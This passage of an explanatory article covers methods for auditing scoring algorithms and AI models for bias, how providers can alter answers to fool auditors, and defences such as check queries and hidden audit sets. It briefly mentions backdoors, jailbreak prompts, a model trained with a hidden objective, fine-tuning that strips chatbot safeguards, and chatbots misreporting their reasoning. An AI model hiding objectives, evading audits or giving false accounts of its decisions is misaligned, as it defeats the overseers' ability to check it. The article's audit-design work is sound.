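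If the lender declines both groups at the same rate, the auditor wins and loses equally often and makes no money on average. The probability that she ever reaches $20 is then at most 1 in 20, since otherwise she would profit on average from a fair game. This holds however often she checks her balance, so she can stop and report a gap as soon as she has $20, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the lender declines 30% of group 1 and 20% of group 2, she wins 24% of rounds, loses 14%, and needs roughly 230 rounds on average to reach $20. In the real method, an algorithm adjusts the size and direction of each bet using the earlier rounds.

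The gambler can also bet that the gap exceeds a tolerance. The expected number of rounds then grows with 1/(gap − tolerance)², according to a formula that Chugg and colleagues derive. With a tolerance of 5 points, a gap of 6 points takes at least 25 times as many rounds as a gap of 10. Any audit method needs many queries when the gap is close to the tolerance.

Bharti, Pal and Sulam (2026), in *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing*, extend the approach to many groups, with one gambler for each. A Bonferroni correction for 20 groups would require one of the gamblers to reach $400 instead of $20, which takes more queries than necessary if many groups have a small problem. If all 20 gamblers have $1.20, multiplying their balances gives $38, which is more than the $20 needed to stop. Multiplying works badly if only one group has a problem, because gamblers who bet on fairly treated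 groups can lose money and lower the product. Bharti and colleagues therefore recommend a test that combines multiplying with averaging. It can show that at least one group has a problem, but not which one.

### Decisions, scores or log-odds

A sequential audit can also end sooner if the system returns more than a decision. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, trained neural networks to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. For each network, they audited the difference between the shares of men and women predicted to earn above that amount, with a tolerance of 5 percentage points.

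After each query, the test compares the best-fitting gap above 5 points with the best-fitting gap of 5 points or less. It reports a violation if the larger gap makes the answers at least 16 times as likely as the smaller gap does, and clears the model if the smaller gap makes them at least 4.75 times as likely. Otherwise the auditor continues, up to 4,000 queries. The table gives the average number of queries over 20 runs.

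| Data | True gap | Decisions only | Scores | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Californian census survey | 9.2 points | 2,349 | 2,157 | 708 |
| Adult, a standard income dataset | 17.2 points | 191 | 94 | 77 |

The size of the gap made more difference than the type of output. The drop from 2,349 queries to 708 is also less impressive because the two tests measure different things. The log-odds test compares men's and women's average log-odds, using a separate tolerance that the researchers had to choose for that scale. Average log-odds can differ without affecting any decisions, as they do for the toy lender's applicants with clean records, who all get loans. Pitsiorlas and colleagues acknowledge that the test is only a proxy for the rule about decisions.

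The advantage of log-odds disappeared when the audits covered only people who actually earned more than $50,000. On the Californian data, the network's gap for these people was 2.0 points, within the tolerance. Audits using decisions cleared the network after an average of 2,711 queries and audits using scores after 1,060, but audits using log-odds often reached no verdict. On the Adult data, the gap was 7.5 points, and 80% of the audits using decisions ended without a verdict.

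An audit that can stop early can also miss a violation. For the 9.2-point gap, the sequential audit of decisions found the violation in 75% of runs and reached no verdict in the rest, while a test that used all 4,000 queries was right every time. The stopping thresholds also have no exact guarantee about false alarms, unlike the gambler's $20 threshold.

### Choosing the next query

Pitsiorlas and colleagues' auditor took cases in random order. In active auditing, the auditor chooses each case by how much the answer would reduce the remaining uncertainty. Yan and Zhang (2022) began this line of research with *Active Fairness Auditing*.

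Suppose an auditor knows that a lender declines everybody whose debts exceed a certain percentage of their income, but doesn't know the percentage. The auditor first submits an applicant whose debts are 50% of their income. If the lender approves, the cut-off is higher, so the next query is at 75%. Seven queries made this way locate the cut-off to within one percentage point. If the auditor also knows how debt-to-income ratios are distributed in each of two groups, they can use the cut-off to calculate the groups' rejection rates.

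Yan and Zhang generalise this. The auditor tracks every model that fits the answers so far (the version space) and works out the gap each one would produce. If the acceptable error is ε, the audit can stop once all these gaps lie within 2ε of one another, even if several models remain, because the midpoint of their range is then within ε of the true gap.

Random sampling takes on the order of 1/ε² queries, or 2,500 for an error ε of 2 points. An auditor may need far fewer if the model compares a weighted sum of *d* inputs with a cut-off and the data are well behaved. The auditor can then learn the whole model with about *d* × ln(1/ε) queries, which is 39 for ten inputs at the same error. Both figures leave out constant factors, so they show how the number of queries grows, not how many a real audit would need.

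To save queries, the auditor also has to know what kind of model they are auditing. If it could be anything, its answer about one applicant implies nothing about the next, and the auditor might as well sample at random. Yan and Zhang found the deterministic method that needs the fewest queries in the worst case, but it takes too much computation to be practical, so they also designed a randomised method that needs almost as few.

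### BAFA

Nobody can list every language model that fits a set of answers. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, get around this with the Bounded Active Fairness Auditor (BAFA), which looks only for the two extremes. BAFA estimates the difference in AUC between two groups, or how much better the audited model ranks cases from one group than from the other. The auditor starts with a large pool of texts and already knows the correct label and the group for each. The audit then goes as follows:

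1. Query a small sample of texts that covers both groups and both labels.
2. Train two small language models to reproduce the audited model's scores on those texts, within a set tolerance. Train one to make the gap between the groups as large as possible and the other to make it as small as possible. Their gaps are the upper and lower bounds.
3. If the bounds are close enough together, stop and report the midpoint.
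4. Otherwise, query the texts on which the two small models disagree most, giving extra weight to combinations of group and label that the audit has neglected.
5. Return to step 2.

If the bounds are 0.08 and 0.20, the estimate is 0.14, give or take 0.06. Suppose one small model scores a text at 0.9 and the other scores it at 0.2. The audited model's score must differ from at least one of them, so querying the audited model on that text is likely to narrow the range between the bounds.

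Hartmann and colleagues compared BAFA with stratified sampling, which draws texts at random but keeps the groups in proportion. The table shows how many queries each method needed before its average error fell below a target.

| Audited system | Target error | BAFA | Stratified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate-speech detector | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Hate-speech detector | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, inferring occupations from biographies | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
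| GPT-4.1-mini, inferring occupations from biographies | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The hate-speech detector was easy to audit because the researchers had flipped labels in its training data for comments about marginalised groups, which produced a gap of about 0.14. Stratified sampling needed 41 times as many queries as BAFA to reach the stricter target. That ratio is uncertain because the 95% interval for stratified sampling ran from 1,268 to 7,652 queries.

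The results for GPT-4.1-mini are weaker. Its true gap between men and women was only about 0.02 to 0.045, so an auditor who guessed a gap of zero without sending any queries would have been within 0.05. The small models also imitated it poorly. BAFA's bounds contained the true gap in only 33% of rounds, compared with 95% for the hate-speech detector. On average the bounds missed it by about 0.01, a large error for such a small gap.

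The query counts in the table come from comparing BAFA's estimates with the true gap. A real auditor doesn't know the true gap and has to use the bounds to decide when to stop. Hartmann and colleagues suggest declaring a violation only if the lower bound is above the legal limit. That is sensible, but the auditor first needs some evidence that the bounds are trustworthy for the system being audited.

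BAFA also reduces only the number of queries. The auditor still needs labels for the whole pool and has to retrain the small models every round, which takes a lot of computing power. BAFA is most useful when a provider charges heavily for queries or limits their number. When queries are cheap, random sampling is easier to carry out and to defend in court.

### Several groups at once

With more than two groups, an auditor may want to know the largest gap between any two of them. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) proposes an algorithm for this, *k*-ALeBi. The auditor submits one case from each group together and gets back only comparisons between them. Each comparison shows whether two cases got the same decision and, if not, which did better, so four groups give six comparisons. The auditor keeps a version space of possible comparison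 patterns and submits a set of cases only if the remaining patterns disagree about it.

Ajarra and Basu tested *k*-ALeBi on models trained on COMPAS, German credit and student data. After 1,000 queries, it generally had a smaller error than random sampling or reconstructing the model. Reconstruction could have almost no error, but only when it identified the right model from a finite list of candidates. The auditor can also use the learned comparisons to see where a gap is largest, for example among defendants with several previous arrests.

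Returning only comparisons is meant partly to keep the model secret, but when decisions are yes-or-no, a comparison can still reveal individual decisions. If an applicant from group 1 did better than one from group 2, the lender must have approved the first and declined the second. The company would also have to build a special interface for these queries, since an ordinary application form returns a decision about one person. Each query about four groups uses four cases, so 1,000 queries use 4,000 cases.

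### Whose cases to send

A gap in approval rates depends on the population as well as the model. The toy lender's decisions depend on the district only for applicants with exactly one missed payment. If these make up 10% of applicants in both districts, the gap is 10 points; if they make up 60%, it is 60 points. If an auditor sends the wrong mix of applicants, sending more of them will only make the wrong answer look more certain.

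Outside auditors seldom have a representative set of cases. *P2NIA* (2025) points out that auditors are unlikely to know the distribution of the training data without the company's cooperation, so they have to put together their own queries. Cen and Alur consider the test population the key information needed beyond query access for an audit under New York's law, because selection rates are easy to estimate once the population is known. The law doesn't specify what period an employer's data must cover, which leaves room to choose a flattering one.

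An auditor who knows how the cases differ from the real population can correct for the difference by weighting them. Suppose half the auditor's cases from each district have a clean record and half have one missed payment, but among real applicants the shares are 80% and 20%. Each case's weight is its type's share of real applicants divided by that type's share of the sample, so clean records get a weight of 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, and cases with one missed payment get 0.4. Weighting reduces the approval gap from 50 points to 20.

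Chugg and colleagues built such weights into the gambler's bets and tried them on insurance records sampled unevenly across four American regions. The audits took longer than with an even sample, but the false-alarm rate stayed within its limit. The auditor needs a source for the real shares. A census may supply them, but it covers everyone who lives in a district, not just those who apply for loans. Weighting also can't make up for people who are missing altogether. If none of the auditor's cases has exactly one missed payment, the auditor can't use weights to discover that the lender treats the two districts differently.

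## When the provider can change its answers for the auditor

The calculations so far assume that the auditor gets the same answers as an ordinary user would. But the provider, the company or agency that runs the system, controls those answers and can change them whenever it can tell the auditor's queries from everyone else's. This is easy in a declared audit, because the provider knows who is asking and may even receive all the cases in a single file. A lender that wanted to pass could leave its model unchanged and alter a few answers before returning the file.

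A subtler option is to give truthful answers but fix only the cases that the auditor is likely to look at.

### The searches Japanese regulators were making

Meta did something similar with adverts, according to internal documents that Jeff Horwitz of Reuters described on 31 December 2025 (reprinted in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*). In 2024, Japanese regulators were upset about a flood of scam adverts on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta feared that Japan would make it verify every advertiser's identity. It also knew the regulators were judging its progress by searching its Ad Library, a public database of the adverts on its platforms.

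Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used most often to find scam adverts in the library. They ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted apparently fraudulent adverts from both the library and the platforms. According to the documents, the aim was to make such content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Eventually the staff went four days without finding a scam advert. A prominent legislator said that fraudulent adverts were decreasing, and Japan did not introduce the verification rule, although the story doesn't establish that the cleaner search results were the reason. Meta later used the tactic in other countries, with a list of likely search terms for each.

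Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that there was nothing misleading about removing scam adverts, and that fewer scams in the library meant fewer on the platforms. He also said that users' reports of scams had fallen by 50% in a year.

Stone is right that the deleted adverts were really gone, but the searches were no longer a fair test. Suppose the platforms carry 10,000 scam adverts and the regulators' searches turn up 500. Deleting those 500 removes every scam the regulators can see but only 5% of the total. The fall in users' reports would be better evidence of progress, though the figure comes from Meta.

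On 3 December 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta's handling of scam adverts broke EU law, and Meta "firmly" rejected the finding, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). The reported findings concern how Meta assesses the risk and detects fake accounts, not the library searches.

### Two answers in 400

A bias audit is easy to cheat because it reduces hundreds of answers to one number. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many answers a provider has to change to pass.

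Take an audit set of 400 loan applicants, with 200 from each of two groups. A group's approval rate is the number of approvals divided by 200, so changing one answer moves one group's rate by 1/200, or half a percentage point. If the gap between the groups is one point over the limit, the lender can pass by approving two more people from the group with the lower rate. In general,

changes needed = (true gap − tolerance) × (number of people in the smaller group)

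rounded up to a whole number. The smaller group matters because each answer counts for more there. If the audit set has 40 people from one group and 360 from the other, a single change in the smaller group moves its rate by 2.5 points, so one false answer is enough to hide the extra point.

If the law allows a gap of 5 percentage points, a lender that declines 30% of one group and 20% of the other would have to change ten answers out of 400 to pass the audit. A bigger audit reduces sampling error but doesn't make cheating much harder. With 3,550 people per group, the lender would need to change 178 answers, which is still 2.5% of the total and as easy for a computer as changing ten.

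The lender has to know each applicant's group, but Godinot and colleagues note that providers can often infer this. The lender can also choose to give false answers about applicants who were close to the cut-off, so that no single false answer looks strange by itself.

### Check queries

One defence is to include some queries whose true answers the auditor already knows. Godinot and colleagues call these canaries. If the provider changes the answer to even one of them, the auditor can see that something is wrong. The chance of this is

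P(detection) = 1 − (1 − *q* × *m*/*n*)^*k*

where *n* is the number of queries in the audit set, *m* is the number of answers the provider changes, *k* is the number of check queries, and *q* is the probability that the provider fails to recognise a check query as one.

Suppose the provider changes two answers out of 400 and can't recognise any of the 20 check queries, so *q* is 1. Each check query has a 2/400, or 0.5%, chance of being one of the two changed. The chance that none of the 20 is changed is 0.995²⁰, or 90.5%, so the auditor catches the provider about 9.5% of the time. If the provider can recognise half of the check queries and leaves those alone, the chance of catching it drops to 4.9%. If the provider has to change ten answers instead of two and recognises none of the check queries, the chance rises to 40%.

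Adding more check queries helps, but slowly. To have a 95% chance of catching two changes in 400, the auditor would need to know the true answers to 311 of the 400 queries, and would then have little need for the provider's answers. The figure of 311 comes from an exact count, because the formula is an approximation that works best when there are few check queries.

The "true answer" here is the one an ordinary user would get, even if it is a bad prediction. Godinot and colleagues suggest that auditors could get these answers by crowdsourcing labels or by querying the provider's public service. Querying the service is much safer. A model that Godinot and colleagues trained on the COMPAS data was right about two thirds of the time, so even perfect labels would contradict about a third of its unaltered answers. An auditor who treated every contradiction as cheating would accuse even honest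 providers.

### Hiding the audit set

Godinot and colleagues' main proposal is a protocol that hides which answers the auditor is going to use:

1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large set of candidate cases.
2. The provider scores all of them and sends the auditor a digest, a short code that commits the provider to those answers without revealing them.
3. The auditor picks an audit set at random from the candidates, adds a few check queries, and retrieves the answers without the provider learning which ones they are.
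4. The auditor calculates the gap from the retrieved answers, and compares the answers to the check queries with the ones already known.

The third step uses private information retrieval, a technique from cryptography. Suppose the provider's answers to four candidates are 1, 0, 1 and 1, and the auditor wants the third. The auditor encrypts the list 0, 0, 1, 0 and sends it. The provider multiplies each answer by the encrypted number in the same position and adds up the results. The total is 0×1 + 0×0 + 1×1 + 0×1 = 1, in encrypted form that only the auditor can read. The provider does the same arithmetic on every answer and can't tell which one the auditor wanted. The digest lets the auditor check that every retrieval comes from the original list, so the provider can't change its answers halfway through.

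The retrieval itself takes little time and data. With 128 KiB of stored answers, enough for about a million yes-or-no decisions, one retrieval took 1.1 milliseconds and used about 8 KiB of data. With 8 GiB, it took 3.6 seconds and used 2.4 MiB. These times exclude the preparation. The provider also has to score every candidate, which could be expensive if scoring involves human work.

### How much the hidden set helps

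A provider that doesn't know the audit set has to bring down the gap among all the candidates. Godinot and colleagues prove that it will pass with probability at least 1 − δ if it makes this many changes:

(true gap − tolerance + safety margin) × (size of the smaller group among the candidates)

where the safety margin is √(2 ln(4/δ) ÷ *n*min) and *n*min is the size of the smaller group in the audit set. The margin covers the risk that the auditor happens to draw a sample with a larger gap than the candidates have overall.

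Suppose the auditor draws the 400 applicants from 2,000 candidates, half from each group. The lender with the 10-point gap now needs 50 changes to get down to the 5-point limit, compared with ten before. Both are 2.5% of the answers, and the chance of detection depends on that percentage, so it is still 40% with 20 unrecognisable check queries. The hidden set helps because a lender exactly at the limit would fail about half the time by chance, so it has to change more answers to be safer. If it removes the whole gap, it changes 100 answers, or 5%, and the chance of detection rises to 64%.

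Godinot and colleagues applied their formulas to models trained on three datasets. They assumed that the provider wants to hide half of its gap and that each check query has an 80% chance of going unrecognised. The audit set was half the size of the candidate set. The table shows four of their seven comparisons, with 50 check queries.

| Data and groups compared | True gap | Changes, known set | Changes, hidden set | Detection, known set | Detection, hidden set |
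|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 16.4 points | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| COMPAS, gender | 14.8 points | 20 | 79 | 44% | 68% |
| Credit card defaults, gender | 2.8 points | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech on Twitter, language | 0.8 points | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The detection rates are calculated rather than measured on a provider that actually cheated. They also assume a very cautious provider. In all seven comparisons the safety margin was larger than the tolerance, so the provider could not reach the number of changes that the theorem requires, and the figures for the hidden set are for a provider that removes its whole gap. A provider willing to risk failing the audit could change fewer answers and would be harder to catch. The theorem gives a number of changes that is enough to pass, but doesn't prove that fewer would fail.

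Small groups remain hard to audit. In the hate speech data, the smaller group made up only about 8% of the candidates and the gap was tiny, so even 50 check queries were nearly useless. Godinot and colleagues recommend a large, representative candidate set and an audit set that is reasonably balanced between groups. They also suggest making the provider score the smallest group first. The provider would then commit to those answers before seeing the rest, and might have to make its changes in the larger group, where each change has less effect.

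A more basic limit of the protocol is that the provider knows the candidates. It could score all 2,000 with a fairer model and keep using the old one on its customers. The digest would prove only that the provider didn't change its answers, and the auditor would still depend on check queries to discover that customers get different ones. Godinot and colleagues, who call the protocol a proof of concept, say a stronger version would have the provider run its model on encrypted cases that it can't read. That takes far more computing power and often requires modifying the model. Either version needs a regulator who can make the provider take part.

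### Undeclared queries and prior knowledge

The simplest defence is to keep the audit unannounced and send the queries through a public form, like the one Fabris and colleagues used for Italian car insurance. If the provider can't tell which queries come from the auditor, it can only cheat by giving some of its real customers false answers too.

A provider may still detect an auditor who uses its public form if thousands of similar applications come from one computer, or it may guess what the auditor will ask, as Meta did with search terms. Many scores, such as those that welfare offices use to look for fraud, have no public form. When a form exists but allows only a few queries, the auditor may do best to use them as check queries in a larger, declared audit. They should look like ordinary applications, and the auditor should send them before the provider knows there will be an audit.

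An auditor can also use prior knowledge of what the correct answers should be. According to Godinot and colleagues, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues showed in 2025 that this can expose manipulation as long as the provider doesn't know exactly what the auditor knows. For example, an auditor with repayment records might notice that a lender's answers are much less accurate than its model should be. This works best when the provider changes many answers. Changing two answers in 400 lowers accuracy by at most half a percentage point, which no auditor would notice.

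Choosing queries well also gives some protection. An auditor who follows Yan and Zhang's method stops only when every model that fits the answers has nearly the same gap. If the provider later switches to a model of the same kind with a very different gap, at least one of the audited answers must change, and the auditor can detect this by repeating the queries.

### Proofs from the provider

An auditor could demand proof from a provider instead of trying to catch it being dishonest. A zero-knowledge proof lets the provider show that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the model or the data. Godinot and colleagues list several schemes that use such proofs in fairness audits. One, by Franzese and colleagues (2025), covers the data a system receives in actual use, which makes it harder for the provider to keep a separate model for auditors. These schemes need the provider's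 active cooperation and can take a lot of computing power. Secure hardware is another option, but the auditor then has to trust its manufacturer.

The auditor can do less work by letting the company run the evaluation and checking a small part of it. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) shows how small that part can be. In the simplest version, the auditor picks a random set of cases, the company returns its result for each, and the auditor checks that the average matches the company's claim. The auditor then evaluates a few of the cases independently and rejects the claim if any result differs from the company's.

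The number of checks depends on *g*, the difference between an error the auditor would accept and one it wants to reject. Suppose a company claims that its model is right 90% of the time, and the auditor would accept an error of one percentage point in that figure but not three. Then *g* is 2 points, or 0.02. The company needs on the order of 1/*g*², or 2,500, evaluations, but the auditor needs only on the order of 1/*g*, or 50. As with check queries, this is because the company has to falsify at least 2% of the results to shift the average by 2 points, and 150 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one falsified result.

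This could save a lot of money when each evaluation needs a human judge. But judges sometimes disagree, so an honest company might fail some checks. Couteau and colleagues have a version that works despite disagreement, as long as *g* is more than twice the average disagreement. If the two sides' judges disagree on 3% of yes-or-no cases, *g* must be above 6 percentage points, which is too coarse for many audits.

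Comparing two groups' approval rates takes four claims, two for each group: the group's share of all applicants, and the share of all applicants who belong to the group and were approved. Small groups need more precise claims and so more checks. The auditor must still collect about 1/*g*² real cases, and Couteau and colleagues prove that no protocol of this kind can avoid this requirement unless the rate is close to 0% or 100%. If the cases were instead artificial ones from a public generator, a lottery draw could select them after the company has fixed its model. The company would evaluate them once, and any number of auditors could check the results. But the certificate would apply only to the artificial cases, which may not resemble real applicants.

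The scheme is designed to catch a company that lies about its results, but it assumes that the auditor can query the same fixed model that the company evaluated. If the company shows auditors one model and customers another, the auditor's checks will match the company's results and the auditor will accept the claim. The scheme can therefore complement undeclared queries but not replace them.

### When the system changes for innocent reasons

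A changed answer to a check query doesn't prove that anybody cheated. Godinot and colleagues mention a study of political polarisation on Facebook in 2020, during which the algorithm changed without notice. They also cite research interfaces that didn't reflect what users saw, and company data that contained errors. An audit that runs for several weeks may easily cover two versions of a model, and its average results would then describe neither version.

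The auditor can guard against changes to the system during the audit by asking the provider to freeze the version being audited, recording when each answer arrived, and repeating the same few check queries at the beginning, middle and end. If the answers to these queries vary from one minute to the next, the system is probably random. If many of them change on the same day and stay changed, the provider has probably updated its model.

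The direction of the changes can also help show whether they are related to the audit. Suppose 12 check queries come back with different answers. If the changes have nothing to do with the audit, each should be about as likely to widen the gap between groups as to narrow it, and the chance that all 12 narrow it is about 1 in 4,096.

Even that could be innocent, because the provider may have introduced a fairer model. To find out, the auditor can send the same 12 cases through the public service again. If the public service still gives the old answers, the provider is treating the auditor differently. If it gives the new ones, the auditor should also try fresh cases, in case the provider has fixed only the original 12.

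## Whether query access is enough, and how auditors get it

An auditor who could read the provider's code and records would not have to guess from 12 changed answers whether the provider had cheated. Researchers disagree about whether an audit needs that kind of access. The case for managing with queries alone has four premises:

1. What matters legally is how a system treats people.
2. A system's treatment of people shows in its outputs.
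3. The auditor can choose the inputs that matter.
4. The auditor gets the same answers as an ordinary user.

So an auditor who can send queries can find out whether a system complies with the law.

Cen and Alur's reasons support most of this argument, but they conclude only that every auditor should have query access and that some audits need more. Query access doesn't expose a company's code or data. An auditor can use the same test on a points system and a neural network, and can repeat it after the company retrains its model, which makes audits cheap enough to run often. The company also can't easily deny responsibility for what the audit finds. If changing "male" to "female" on an otherwise identical loan application worsens its score, the model caused the difference, whereas a shortage of women in the lender's training data shows only that the model might treat women badly.

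Cen and Alur accept that queries can't show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and might not give a rejected applicant enough information to challenge a decision. They would fill these gaps with extra information, such as the log-probabilities behind an output or a related open-source model. But they think auditors often don't need access to everything that went into a model, because nobody could tailor an audit to every system.

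Casper and colleagues, who write mainly about large AI models, think queries leave out too much. They complain that audit proposals often don't specify what auditors should be able to see, and that companies have lobbied to limit auditors' access. In 2021 Google told the EU that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code, a claim Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated.

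### Failures too rare to find

A system can have far more possible inputs than anyone could test, so an auditor with only query access has to guess which ones matter. Casper and colleagues report that this guesswork is unreliable for finding backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour) and prompts that get around a chatbot's safeguards. This challenges the premise that auditors can choose the inputs that matter, because they may not think of those inputs.

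The objection is stronger the more possible inputs a system has. If nobody has more than ten missed payments, the toy lender can receive only 22 kinds of application, and an auditor can try them all. A questionnaire with 20 yes-or-no questions has about a million possible sets of answers, which a computer could submit in three hours at 100 a second. A chatbot that accepts messages of 100 words or word fragments, each from a vocabulary of 50,000, could receive about 10⁴⁷⁰ different messages.

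An auditor who has a large model's weights can search for failures more efficiently. The auditor can use the weights to calculate gradients, which show how the output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. The auditor can then move step by step towards an input that makes the model fail, instead of trying inputs blindly.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a language model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only send queries failed. One team's failure is weak evidence that query access is not enough, and the experiment doesn't show whether the other teams succeeded because of the weights or the training data.

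Recent evidence on scoring models mostly favours query access. Liu and Yang's language model described stroke models about as well without the weights as with them, and Goyal and colleagues found that extra queries helped more than deeper access when measuring a gap between two groups. Small models can still have narrow, hidden flaws, as Nusrat and Nusrat's radiotherapy networks did, but an auditor who has the resources to search systematically has a good chance of finding them.

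### The reasons behind a score

Casper and colleagues also warn that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still have undesirable biases in its reasoning. It is hard to say whom such a bias harms if it never changes an output. If it does change some outputs, the right query would reveal it, so the problem is again how to find rare failures.

Queries can fail to show why the developers built the system as they did. Suppose two lenders use the toy formula. One got the 0.6 for district B by fitting a model to past repayments, while the other added it to keep out the protected group. Both lenders give the same answer to every query. Under American law, the second lender's purpose makes this disparate treatment, but a case against the first would probably have to rest on disparate impact. The premise that only a system's treatment of people matters is therefore false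 for some laws. Reading the formula wouldn't reveal the purpose either, because both lenders use the same one. The auditor would need emails or testimony.

Casper and colleagues also argue that many black-box techniques for explaining a decision fail to identify which inputs caused it, and that a dishonest company can exploit these techniques to make a harmful decision look innocent. They add that chatbots tend to give inaccurate accounts of how they reached their decisions.

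These are good reasons to distrust an explanation from a surrogate model or from the system itself, but not to distrust a paired query on a form with fixed fields. Paired queries are harder to interpret with a chatbot, because changing a few words can alter the meaning in several ways.

Querying a whole system also doesn't show which part of it produced a result. Suppose the lender first discards forms that look incomplete and then scores the rest. If it turns down an applicant from district B without giving a score, an outsider can't tell which step was responsible, and so which one needs fixing.

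### Repairs, data and documents

Casper and colleagues argue that query-only audits offer little help with repairs. A developer who learns only that certain outputs are bad can retrain the model on those examples, but this may leave the underlying fault in place or introduce new faults. Their point is consistent with all four premises, because an auditor can show that a lender discriminates without knowing how to stop it. The lender's own staff have the formula and can look for the cause.

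But the remedy is sometimes part of the legal dispute. Even if a lender shows that a practice serves a business need, the plaintiff in an American disparate-impact case can win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would meet the same need. Finding an alternative to a credit model usually means training other models, which requires the lender's data.

Documents and training data can also reveal choices that no query would, such as the decision to train the health algorithm to predict cost. Testing a model on cases it was trained on makes it look more accurate than it is, and an auditor who has seen the training data can avoid this. These are strong reasons to give auditors what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access, but not to give them the weights, which contain no record of why anyone chose to predict cost.

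Access to the weights also would not guarantee that auditors are examining the right model. Casper and colleagues list altered answers as a weakness of black-box tests, but a provider willing to give auditors false answers could also give them a different model's weights. An auditor with the weights would still need to make some undeclared queries to check that they belong to the system customers use.

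### Small scorers and large models

| What the auditor wants to find | Small scoring model | Large general model |
|---|---|---|
| Rare failures | Systematic queries can cover most cases | Queries can't cover the inputs; gradients help |
| Which inputs change the output | Paired queries measure this directly | Paired queries are harder to interpret |
| Dangerous abilities the model normally doesn't show | Hardly relevant | The auditor may need to retrain the model |
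| The developers' intentions and choices | Needs documents or testimony | Needs documents or testimony |
| Whether predictions came true | Needs outcome data | Needs outcome data |

The third row is the clearest case for deeper access. Developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, but research cited by Casper and colleagues found that a little further training on harmful examples can almost entirely remove these safeguards. An auditor who wants to know what such a model could do if misused has to try this further training. The same reason doesn't apply to a credit model that returns a number, because it has no hidden ability to help with something like a cyberattack.

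So for most small scorers, the model's internals would add little to a thorough set of queries, though they would be easy to provide. O'Neil told the Super Data Science Podcast that some sentencing scores are just questionnaires whose points somebody adds up. An auditor could read such a formula in minutes. Outcome data is what an auditor of a small scorer most often lacks, and neither queries nor weights can supply it.

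The two papers disagree less than the title of *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* suggests. Cen and Alur propose a minimum level of access, while Casper and colleagues want greater access where people expect greater scrutiny. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to disclose what access they had, which is sensible whoever is right about the rest. To protect trade secrets, they suggest "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any test on a model but can't copy its weights.

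The remaining disagreement is about what access auditors should normally expect. A city with thousands of employers can't pay for a detailed inspection of every hiring tool, so Cen and Alur's concern about scale is persuasive there. Only a handful of companies make the most powerful general models, so inspecting those thoroughly is affordable.

### How outsiders get in

No company has offered most outside auditors either query access or weights, so they don't get to choose between the two. The easiest way to query a scoring algorithm is through a public form, such as the one on the Italian insurance comparison site. If a website requires a login, an auditor can create test accounts for invented people. Neither method works for a score that a company calculates only for its clients, as SafeRent does for landlords.

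Auditors can also ask real people for their data. In 2018, the German campaign OpenSCHUFA asked people to request their files from Schufa, the country's largest credit bureau, and donate them for analysis. Journalists found that some donors had poor scores even though their files contained nothing negative. Auditors can use donated files to show that such cases exist, but not to estimate how common they are, because people who suspect a problem with their score are more likely to take part.

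When a public body uses a score, an auditor may be able to get past records through freedom-of-information laws, as ProPublica did for its audit of COMPAS. These laws generally don't cover private companies, and an agency may refuse to release a vendor's trade secrets.

A court can order a company to hand over much more. O'Neil founded a non-profit, OCEAN, to do data analysis for lawyers who represent people harmed by technology and can't afford her firm's fees. Part of her job is telling them what data to request from the other side. The drawback is secrecy. She said on the Super Data Science Podcast that the payday lending case was one of very few she could discuss, because it had ended in a public settlement.

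Companies that voluntarily give auditors access often do so because they fear regulators and lawsuits. O'Neil said that her private clients, who usually have these worries, disappeared after Donald Trump's re-election. If she is right about their motives, weaker enforcement also means fewer audits with inside access.

### Legal risks in the United States

An auditor who sends invented applicants to a website may break its terms of use, which often forbid false information and automated queries. For years, American researchers feared that breaking these terms was also a crime. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed their authorised access, and some prosecutors argued that this covered anyone who broke a website's terms.

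Researchers who wanted to use fake profiles to test job websites for discrimination challenged the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in court. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal judge ruled that breaking a public website's terms of use would not by itself violate the Act. A year later, the Supreme Court narrowed the Act in *Van Buren v. United States*. It ruled that a police officer who searched a licence-plate database for an improper purpose, in return for money, had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database. The Court left open whether a contract alone, without a technical barrier such as a password, can put part of a computer off limits.

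In 2022, the Department of Justice announced that creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites, in violation of the sites' terms of service, would not be enough for federal charges. That covers much of what an auditor of scoring systems would want to do, but it is a prosecution policy, which a later administration can change.

A company can still sue for breach of contract. The data company hiQ Labs used automated software to collect public profiles from LinkedIn. In 2022 an appeals court found that this probably didn't violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Later that year, a lower court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ agreed to a judgment of $500,000. Few journalists or small charities could afford such a judgment, though a university might.

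A company can also shut the auditor out. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political adverts through a browser extension that volunteers had installed. An auditor can reduce these risks by using forms that need no login, sending queries slowly and never completing a purchase. But sending queries slowly limits their number, so legal caution can make an audit less precise.

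### Data access under the EU's Digital Services Act

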